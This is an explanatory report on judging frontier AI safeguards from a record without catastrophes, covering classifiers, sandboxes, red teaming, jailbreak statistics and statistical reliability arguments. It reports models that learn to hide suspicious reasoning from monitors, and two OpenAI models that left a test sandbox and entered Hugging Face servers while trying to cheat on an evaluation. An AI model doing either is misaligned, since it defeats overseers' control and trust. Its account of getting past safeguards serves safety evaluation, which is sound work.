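# Evidence that frontier AI safeguards work when no catastrophe has occurred

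## What it means for an AI safeguard to work

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps people from using an AI model for serious harm, or keeps the model from causing such harm by its own actions. Developers put their most elaborate safeguards on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These safeguards are meant to prevent rare but very large harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with a model's help or a cyberattack that takes down a power grid. Nobody has publicly tied a disaster of that size to a frontier model, so developers and regulators can't judge the safeguards in the usual way, by counting accidents before and after their introduction.

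### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training changes the model itself. A language model first learns from enormous amounts of text, some of it useful for making weapons, and developers then train it how to respond. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers also invent attacks and train the model to withstand them. But the model still has the dangerous knowledge, and a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) can bring it out. Removing the knowledge is difficult. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among its member companies, points out that data on pathogens also serve vaccine research, and that a user can supply the missing material in the prompt to a model trained on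 filtered data.

A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. It can screen an answer while the model is still writing and cut it off mid-sentence. Kaj Sotala described what was probably such a case in a comment under Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). He had asked Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, and the chat shut down. He guessed that the genetically engineered characters in his setting had triggered a filter for bioengineering. If he guessed right, this was overblocking, which is when a safeguard refuses harmless requests.

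Some safeguards apply to users, whom developers may ban, ask for identification or report to the police. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* draws on an arrest report from autumn 2026 to describe how Anthropic scans chats for threatening content and passes severe cases to human reviewers, who in this case went to the police. Identifying a user achieves little unless somebody acts. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for not warning police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The lawsuit says the company had identified the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack.

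Developers can also restrict access by releasing a model in stages or limiting its riskiest capabilities to verified users. They have to restrict access to the model's weights too, the numbers that determine its answers, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the classifiers and train it to stop refusing. Open-weight models are the extreme case because anyone can download them. In the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. They also noted that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can undo techniques meant to make open models resist harmful modification.

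AI agents, which are models that use tools to do things like run code, send e-mails and buy things, need further measures. Developers limit an agent's permissions and confine it to a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep it from acting directly on the outside world. They may also have the user confirm a plan before the agent carries it out. They monitor the agent's actions and, where the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning too. But Bengio and colleagues explain that if developers give the model feedback based on its written reasoning, it may learn to conceal the suspicious steps and still produce the unwanted behaviour.

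Developers stack these measures, a strategy they call defence in depth. It is usually compared to a row of slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat gets through only if the holes line up. This comparison overstates the protection when an attacker can study each layer in turn, and research has found that attacks built to break each layer can defeat several together. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing both the individual safeguards and the whole stack.

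Most of the evidence concerns safeguards against human misuse. There is much less for sandboxes and agent monitoring, which guard mainly against the model's own unwanted actions. This is partly because misuse is easier to test. A skilled tester can pose as a criminal and try to get a weapon recipe out of a model, which tests refusals and classifiers directly. Testing safeguards against a model that pursues something its developers never intended is harder, because testers must first guess what form the behaviour would take. The risks that are easiest to test may not be the greatest. Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch, considers misaligned models and stolen weights much larger problems than misuse by customers.

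### Effectiveness as a comparison

The effectiveness of a safeguard is the share of expected harm that it removes, compared with the same model without it. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all of them, and it counts only what the model's help or actions add. In symbols:

effectiveness = 1 − H₁ / H₀

H₁ is the expected harm from a model with its safeguard on. H₀ is the expected harm from the same model with the safeguard off, available to the same users in an otherwise identical world. The safeguard's effectiveness is the share of H₀ that it prevents. If the model would cause 100 deaths a year on average without the safeguard and 10 with it, the safeguard is 90 per cent effective.

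H₀, the expected harm without the safeguard, always has to be inferred. Nobody can release the same model into the same world both with and without its safeguard, and it would be wrong to release a dangerous model unguarded to see what happens. H₁, the expected harm with the safeguard, is only a little easier to estimate, because a few years of data reveal little about the expected harm from a very rare event.

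The share of dangerous requests that a safeguard blocks can be a badly misleading measure of whether it works, because a determined attacker tries again. Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injections as inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards, and report that attackers who get ten tries succeed about half the time. If the tries were independent, a safeguard that blocked 93% of individual attempts would still let about half of these attackers through.

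Effectiveness also differs from uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to cause harm with access to the model than without it. But if an unguarded model gives no uplift and does nothing harmful by itself, H₀ is zero, so the safeguard has no harm to remove and its effectiveness is undefined.

If a blocked attacker switches to a downloadable model of similar ability and succeeds, the first developer's refusal has changed only which model helped him. Stein-Perlman concludes that, in practice, a developer need only keep its model from adding to the help that open, weakly guarded and stolen models already offer.

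A single percentage also hides differences between attackers. The same safeguard might stop nearly every novice but barely slow a state laboratory, which is why the Frontier Model Forum wants developers to work out who might attack, and with what resources, before they choose or assess a safeguard. The formula leaves out overblocking too, so a model that refused every request would score 100 per cent on preventing misuse.

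### What has happened, and what a quiet record leaves open

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly attributed a mass-casualty biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack, or a catastrophic cyberattack, to help from a frontier model. The blogger thezvi judged in *AI #192*, a weekly survey of AI news from autumn 2026, that red teamers and other well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, that no major damage had followed, and that this could not last. The opening survey in thezvi's *AI #197*, from early December, covers urgent joint statements on advances in cryptography and cybersecurity but names no catastrophe caused by AI. These are one commentator's readings of the news. Smaller events are easier to overlook than a catastrophe would be, and according to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 called systematic data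 on AI-related harms limited for the vast majority of risks.

Serious incidents have occurred short of catastrophe. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left the isolated environment of a hacking test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had ordered them to do so. The models were trying to cheat on an evaluation, as Infobae reported in *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance, cyber operations and biological misuse.

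Meyer (November 2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. This was a test and no attack followed, but it suggests that no catastrophe occurred during a period when the safeguards were failing, at least for these requests. The result does not necessarily apply to every safeguard, since the stricter protections that Anthropic introduced in 2025 narrowly targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

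A quiet record has four possible explanations. The model could not have helped; nobody capable tried; other barriers stopped those who did; or the safeguard worked. They can all be partly true at once. A crude model of misuse shows how they mix:

expected catastrophes per year = N × q × u × r

The expected number of catastrophes in a year is N × q × u × r, where N is the number of serious attempts, q is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguard, u is the chance that the model's help then makes the plan workable, and r is the chance that every other barrier fails. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten attempts a year and that u and r are each 0.1. With no safeguard, q is 1 and the expected number is 0.1, so about nine years in ten pass without a catastrophe. A safeguard that stops 90 per cent of attackers lowers that number to 0.01. The risk falls tenfold, but in most years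 an observer would see no difference.

Before 2025, developers themselves said that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, so of the four explanations, the weakness of the models most easily accounts for the absence of a catastrophe in those years. That explanation has since become less convincing. Stein-Perlman cites the Virology Capabilities Test, on which frontier models outperform almost all expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialties. However, answering questions is very different from growing a virus, so weakness may still be part of the explanation.

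It now seems more likely that capable actors have tried to misuse AI. Past examples of biological misuse had generally come from research settings, according to The New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's September 2026 report described five cases of dual-use biological research, meaning research that can serve medicine or weapons. The company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards in response, according to Fox Business in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. WDBO reported that one request was for help making a virus more harmful. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, attributed activity it described to state-sponsored weapons developers.

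Intent is hard to prove in such cases. Anthropic warned, in a passage KEYT quoted, that the beneficial uses of AI in biology can give bad actors "plausible deniability". The account also comes from Anthropic, whose safeguards it credits and which was planning to sell shares to the public at the time. A ban shows that Anthropic noticed a user, but we again cannot observe whether that user would otherwise have succeeded.

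Barriers outside the model are the hardest to assess. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and enough time before anyone notices. The safeguard gets credit for the absence of a catastrophe only to the extent that these other explanations don't account for it. Nobody has measured them well, so the safeguard could deserve most of the credit or almost none.

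### Why the question became pressing in 2025

Stein-Perlman observes that developers can show an AI system is safe either by showing that it lacks dangerous capabilities or by showing that it is safe even if it has them. Until spring 2025, they relied on the first method. Between May and August 2025, four developers said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, enough to give extremists, but not states, substantial help towards making a bioweapon. The table lists these models and Stein-Perlman's assessment, as of August 2025, of what each company had disclosed about its safeguards against misuse.

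| Developer | Models (2025) | Disclosure, as Stein-Perlman judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August) | Reasonable plan built on classifiers; decent evidence of robustness, the best of the four |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent (July), GPT-5 (August) | Similar plan, decent evidence |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | Almost no information |
| xAI | Grok 4 (released July, capability announced August) | "Filters", without an explanation of what they are or how good |

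Bengio and colleagues describe the same change at the first three companies, which could not rule out through pre-release tests that their new models might help someone create biological weapons. This is a weaker claim than finding that the models could help. Anthropic called its step precautionary. Stein-Perlman thinks the companies had never properly shown that the previous generation of models was harmless.

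Still, the change means that the case for release now rests on the safeguard. When models could give an attacker little help, a weak safeguard did little damage. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage procedure in which developers test a model for dangerous capabilities and, if it crosses a threshold, add safeguards, assess how effective these are, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Any error in the estimate of effectiveness directly affects that decision. Stein-Perlman thought even the better disclosures of 2025 fell short of a full safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He was even more doubtful about the companies' claims to protect their model weights from theft.

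In the foreword to the International AI Safety Report's second key update, from November 2025, the report's chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote that it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms". Bengio and colleagues attribute this partly to the pace of development, which makes realistic tests and systematic data hard to obtain, and partly to a shortage of shared metrics. They also cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. The February 2026 report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, called it "unclear" whether current safeguards would be effective enough for more capable systems. Both statements are about uncertain evidence, so safeguards could still work very well or hardly at all.

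Without that comparison, people have to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence. The absence of a catastrophe so far is itself some statistical evidence. Red teaming, the authorised attempt to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses, provides surrogate measures, which are measurable substitutes for the outcome of interest, such as the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak. Jailbreak bounties bring in more attackers by paying outsiders who report a working jailbreak. Researchers use risk models to try to estimate expected harm from the effort an attack takes. Near misses, events in which a safeguard failed or faced a real test and no catastrophe followed, provide evidence from actual use, while aviation and nuclear engineering offer older ways of reasoning about rare disasters. All this evidence needs to be strongest when a government considers a mandate, a binding legal duty to have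 a safeguard or to reach a stated level of protection.

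## What a record without catastrophes can show

### The rule of three

A run of attempts without a single failure still limits how often failures can plausibly happen. Suppose that a safeguard faces n attempts, that each has the same chance p of ending in failure, and that no attempt affects another. The chance of getting through all n without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the luckier such a run would be. Statisticians conventionally stop putting a result down to luck at one chance in twenty, so they look for the p that solves

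(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for complications that haven't occurred yet. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, credit the seminal discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), who stressed that seeing no events doesn't mean the risk is zero.

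After 5 attempts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 45%. (This comes from the exact equation, because the 3/n approximation is inaccurate for so few attempts and would give 60%.) After 300 attempts without a failure the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%, so lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many attempts.

The 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The probability that the system is better than the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand.

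When developers test a classifier on prepared examples, they can choose the number of examples, n. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) calculates the numbers needed for software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. To support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the software misses fewer than 5% of minors, it has to catch all of about 60 minors tested. For 0.5% the test needs about 600 minors, and for 0.2% about 1,500. When the researchers ran a simulation with the threshold just high enough to catch every minor in the test, the software also flagged between 18% and 29% of adults, the age-check equivalent of overblocking. They treat the sample sizes as a rule of thumb, because the formula assumes that all minors are equally hard to recognise, and a 17-year-old passes for an adult more easily than a 12-year-old.

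Nobody knows how many serious attempts AI safeguards have faced, meaning attempts by people with the intent and at least some of the means to go through with an attack. Developers can count requests, but a curious student's question doesn't test whether a safeguard would stop a terrorist. If all five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report were serious attempts and none led to harm, the upper bound on the chance that a serious attempt leads to harm would be 45%, at 95% confidence. But some of the cases may have been innocent, and nobody knows how many attempts went unnoticed, at Anthropic or anywhere else.

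Even if someone could count the attempts, the absence of catastrophes would put an upper limit only on the product q × u × r from the earlier model of misuse, where q is the chance of getting past the safeguard, and u and r depend on the model's usefulness and the other barriers. If u and r are each 0.1, only one attempt in a hundred would end in catastrophe with no safeguard at all. In that case, 300 attempts without a catastrophe would be barely enough to rule out a useless safeguard, and would take thirty years at ten serious attempts a year.

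### How far a quiet year counts in the safeguard's favour

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. To judge how much the safeguard contributed to a year without a catastrophe, we have to compare the explanation that it works with the explanation that it does nothing.

Let λ be the number of catastrophes one would expect in a year without the safeguard, and let e be the safeguard's effectiveness, here the share of those catastrophes that it prevents. If catastrophes occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a year with none is exp(−expected number), by the Poisson distribution. With a useless safeguard this is exp(−λ). With a working one it is exp(−λ(1 − e)). Dividing the second expression by the first gives

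likelihood ratio = exp(λ × e)

One year without a catastrophe should multiply the odds that the safeguard works by this factor. The table shows the result for a safeguard that would prevent 99% of catastrophes if it works, starting from even odds that it does.

| Catastrophes expected per year without the safeguard (λ) | Likelihood ratio after one quiet year | A 50% belief that the safeguard works becomes | Quiet years needed for a ratio of 19 |
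|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 50.5% | 149 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 52.5% | 30 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 3 |
| 3 | about 19 | 95% | 1 |

The absence of a harm is weaker evidence that a safeguard works if the harm would have been rare anyway. If three catastrophes a year were expected without the safeguard, a year with none would be remarkable, and the safeguard would be the obvious explanation. But if only one were expected every fifty years, a year with none would be likely with or without the safeguard. This makes a clean record weak evidence for the strictest frontier AI safeguards, because they are meant to prevent harms that most people would expect to be rare.

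A year without catastrophes also does little to distinguish a good safeguard from an excellent one. A safeguard that prevents 90% of catastrophes lets through ten times as many as one that prevents 99%, but even at λ = 3, a year without catastrophes is only exp(0.27), or about 1.3, times as likely under the better safeguard.

The calculation also treats λ as known, when it isn't. A quiet year is evidence that the safeguard works, but also that there was little to prevent. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 3, and that in either case the safeguard is equally likely to prevent 99% of catastrophes or none. One quiet year raises the probability that the safeguard works from 50% to 66%, and lowers the probability that the model was very dangerous from 50% to 34%. The only combination it nearly eliminates is a very dangerous model with a useless safeguard. Ten quiet years would raise the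 probability that the safeguard works to only 68%, because they are also likely if the danger was always small and the safeguard useless. Crediting the safeguard therefore requires separate evidence that the model would have done harm without it.

### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago with software that must almost never fail. The most often quoted requirement, from civil aviation, is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, or one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that testing could not show that complex software met such a figure. The requirement is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

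They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches the software run for t₀ hours without a failure. This observer should give another t hours without failure a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A period without failure justifies even odds that the next period of the same length will also pass without failure. Justifying even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore requires observing a billion hours without failure, which takes about 114,000 years.

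By this measure, AI safeguards have a very short record. Anthropic's stricter protections took effect in May 2025, so by early December 2026 they had been in place for about nineteen months. If we treat all the guarded models of that period as one unchanging system, an observer with no prior opinion could put the chance of no catastrophe at 95% for the next month and 50% for the next nineteen months.

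In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With one copy running, the wait would be 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still be 114 years, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

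Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because common faults tend to come first and the rare ones that remain take longer to show up. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the total test time grew almost twelvefold while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program and estimated that testers would have to find and remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

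Self-driving cars brought the argument to a wider public. In the United States, human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe. The answer is 275 million miles, which is the rule of three applied to the human death rate (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Since real cars will have some fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

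*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper, cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement over human drivers, and objects that the normal distribution behind such figures is inaccurate for low numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't apply to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula for zero failures. It also matters little for the 8.8 billion miles, because that calculation assumes 96 deaths, enough for the normal approximation to work.

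Cars are easier to assess than AI safeguards because an odometer counts the trials, fatal crashes come to light, and human drivers provide a benchmark. Developers of AI safeguards have no count of serious attempts at misuse and no measured rate of harm from unguarded models. More encouragingly, RAND found that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and ordinary crashes, at least if the cars drove without fault, because these are so much more common than deaths. Small failures give evidence much sooner than large ones, provided that the two are related.

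Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. It can still be doubtful whether such a test resembles real use and recognises failures when they occur. AI developers can similarly run a million automated attacks on a classifier. If it stops them all, the rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than three in a million for attacks of that kind, but a skilled and patient human may attack differently. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that readers had taken their 1993 paper to set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

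### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it drives its first mile. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as the record grows. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, so analysts tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve. When the record contains no failures, the answer may depend mostly on that choice, which would hardly matter if there were many.

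Operating records nearly always contain no catastrophic failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, explain that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old data obsolete. The record for the current design therefore contains no such failures, and the usual estimators give very optimistic estimates from it.

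Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the prior beliefs he can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below ε", where ε is the designers' target. Many prior distributions fit this statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim and reports that level of confidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

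If the claim is that the failure rate is no higher than some bound p, and the record shows n trials without a failure, the worst prior has a simple form. It puts the assessor's confidence, θ, on a failure rate of exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the target. It puts all the remaining probability just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. The result is

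odds that the claim is true ≈ θ / (1 − θ) × exp(n × (p − ε))

This has the same structure as the calculation for a quiet year, prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND problem in 2020. They supposed that a company had designed its cars to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, and they wanted 95% confidence that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the company had met its target would need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and one who started at 10% would need 476 million.

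Suppose the claim about an AI safeguard is that no more than 1% of serious attempts to defeat it succeed. The rule of three requires about 300 attempts without a success. Someone who is 90% confident beforehand that the true rate is below 0.01% would need only about 75, but someone who is 10% confident would need more than 500. The first person needs fewer attempts because he is already confident in a rate a hundred times lower than the one he wants to prove. If he were instead confident only in a rate close to 1%, the record would add almost nothing.

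Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from simulation, or from verifying a car's simpler safety subsystems, such as one that brings it to a safe stop. These subsystems can avoid machine learning, so engineers can check them by conventional means. Refusal training and classifiers can't be checked this way because they are products of machine learning. Conventional checks may work better for permissions and access controls. For the other safeguards, prior confidence has to come mostly from testing them with deliberate attacks.

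A developer's past successes add little evidence that its next model is safe. Littlewood and Strigini show that, starting from no prior knowledge, a development method that has succeeded n times out of n has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. Ten successful models would give 11/12, or about 92%, for the eleventh. That figure assumes that each of the ten models met the very strict safety requirement, which nobody has been able to establish.

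An assessment that is conservative for one claim may also not be conservative for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasise that the worst prior depends on the claim. An assessor who has done the calculation for "fewer than 1% of attacks succeed" has to do it again for "the next hundred attacks will fail". Salako and Muhammad also report that even small departures from a model of independent, identical trials can change the results significantly.

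### Changing models and adaptive attackers

The conditions behind a frontier AI safety record change a lot, because developers replace or update their models every few months. Suppose that safeguards have stopped 300 serious attempts in a row, but that the developer replaced the model after the first 280. The current model has faced only 20 attempts, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 14%. The other 280 are evidence about the current model only to the extent that it is no easier to misuse than the old one. It may well be safer, if the developer has improved its classifiers. But it may also be more capable, so that an attacker who does get through receives better help.

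Fixing a weakness also changes the system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the fixed software for a long time without trouble. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that updates to a self-driving car's learned components would normally invalidate the assumption of a constant failure rate. They defend the assumption as a first approximation where a separate safety subsystem stays the same and provides most of the protection. An AI developer could make a similar argument if the same classifier guarded several generations of models, but better models may produce dangerous answers that an old classifier doesn't recognise.

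Attackers also adapt, since a person who fails to get past a safeguard can try something else and tell others what worked. Suppose there is an undiscovered universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Every attempt fails until somebody finds it, and soon afterwards most attempts succeed. A record of 300 failed attempts from before the discovery suggests that the jailbreak is hard to find, but it doesn't show that the safeguard will stop 99% of attackers the following month. If most of those attempts used the same few prompts, copied from one forum, they also provide far less evidence than 300 independent trials would.

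Suppose developers have found and closed some kinds of attack and want to know how common the most common remaining kind could be. The rule of three is too optimistic for this, because when there are many possible kinds, testers will probably miss a fairly common one by chance. Colombi and colleagues show that for M possible kinds of event and n trials, a safe bound is ln(M/0.05)/n. With 100 kinds and 300 trials, that is 2.5%, compared with 1% under the rule of three. If the number of kinds has no limit, as seems to be true of ways to phrase a deceptive request, they prove that the number of trials alone can't give a useful bound, though the pattern of what has turned up so far still can.

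Safeguards don't fail independently of one another either. If two classifiers each missed one dangerous request in a thousand, and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, because some inputs are hard for everybody. A request that gets past one classifier is probably difficult, so it is more likely than usual to get past the next.

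The most capable attackers may also not have tried yet. Reliability figures hold for the conditions in which they were collected, so a safeguard that only amateurs have attacked has no record against a state weapons programme.

A good reason to keep the arithmetic comes from a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, who had reworked the RAND calculation with his colleagues. He grants that the assumption that nothing changes is normally wrong, but finds it useful for checking whether a safety claim would hold even in that best case. If five serious attempts can't support a claim of 99% protection when the model and the attackers stay the same, they certainly can't when both are changing.

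### Failures that leave no witnesses

Some people worry that a record of survival is biased from the start. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that observers can't find an extinction-level disaster in their own past, and so may underestimate how often such disasters occur. Let a disaster have probability P of happening and probability Q of killing everyone if it does. Among the worlds where somebody is left to look back, the share with the disaster in their past is

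P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

If a disaster has a 50% chance of happening and a 90% chance of killing everyone when it does, survivors have only about a 9% chance of finding one in their past. They would badly underestimate the danger if they judged it by their own history. If the disaster always kills everyone, no survivor will find one in their past, however likely it was.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim of bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). A common reply to arguments for this bias is that survival is itself evidence, because people are more likely to be alive if the risk is low. In John Leslie's story of the firing squad, a prisoner finds himself alive after fifty marksmen have fired. He could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Others answer that we should take our existence as given before we look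 at the record, so the disagreement is about which facts an observer may use as evidence.

The anthropic shadow is the proposed effect that keeps survivors from counting their own survival as evidence of safety, since they could not have observed the alternative. Whether it is real matters little for most of the disasters that AI safeguards are meant to prevent. A biological attack that killed a hundred thousand people would leave billions of witnesses, so its absence is an ordinary observation. The question also matters less for extinction than it seems to. If an unguarded model carried a 1% risk of extinction a year, a year of survival would favor a perfect safeguard over a useless one by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01, and that is all the evidence we would lose if the shadow were real.

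## Expert attempts to break safeguards

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that a safeguard works, so developers and governments pay people to attack it. In red teaming, a team of known skill attacks the safeguard for a known time, whereas the number of serious attackers outside the test is unknown. The testers succeed when the model gives them answers the safeguard should have blocked, so they don't need to harm anyone. The result is usually a surrogate measure, the hours or money the team spent before it had a working jailbreak.

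The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, divides safeguard evaluation into five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards it will use, documents evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards. The institute, a government body, wrote the steps for developers, but they are just as useful for interpreting other people's test results, which mean little unless the reader knows what claim the testers set out to check.

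### From a requirement to a working jailbreak

The institute suggests turning rules for users into requirements for safeguards. For example, if the usage policy forbids malicious cyberattacks, the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer should also say which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop. Experts may break a safeguard that still stops novices, so neither an expert's success nor a novice's failure shows whether it stops the other group.

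The testers next need a list of protected requests, the questions and tasks that the safeguard must block. Developers base this list on scenarios of serious harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three scenarios for cyberattacks: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. OpenAI also developed six stand-in tasks for red-teamers, to prepare for future models that could help experts create new biological threats. In early results, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. OpenAI has shown the scenarios behind these tasks only to a few trusted outsiders because publishing them could help an attacker. Other readers therefore can't judge whether the list covers the most dangerous requests.

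Testers usually look for universal jailbreaks, because a single forbidden answer rarely helps an attacker much. OpenAI expects that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems at many stages, and that a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would have to put in far more effort and would get worse results. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with the leading developers, Davies distinguishes getting a model to say something toxic once from finding a universal jailbreak, which he likens to a recipe for consistently getting accurate and harmful information.

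How long the search takes depends on the testers' skill and on what the developer lets them see. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, access to its internal monitoring models, internal policy guidance and versions of the models with no guardrails for the 2025 tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. This kind of access lets a team attack one layer at a time and see which layer stopped it. Criminals have to guess and risk losing their accounts, but they have no deadline and there may be many of them. An hour of expert testing therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of real attack time.

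Automated testing uses computing time instead of human labor. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single Nvidia A100 GPU to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

A model that complies with a dangerous request may still give a vague or wrong answer, so the institute compares the answers an attack obtains with those of a similarly capable model that has no safeguards. Suppose the unguarded model scores 80 out of 100 on a set of dangerous questions, and the guarded model scores 5 when a tester simply asks. An attack that raises the guarded model's score to 76 has recovered (76 − 5)/(80 − 5), or about 95%, of the performance the safeguard had suppressed. An attack that raises it to 20 has recovered only a fifth, though graders who checked only whether the model had stopped refusing would count it as a success. This method is the closest red teaming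 comes to comparing H₁ with H₀, the expected harm with and without the safeguard, but it uses test scores, which may be a poor guide to harm.

Developers also run fixed lists of prompts, which take little effort to run and repeat. On OpenAI's list of severe biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, responded safely 94.3% of the time, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%. On harmless biology questions, it avoided needless refusals 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7%. These figures measure refusal training alone, without the classifiers. Such tests are useful for tracking overblocking and noticing when a new model has become worse at something. They are weaker evidence of how well a model resists attackers, who can change a prompt after the model refuses it.

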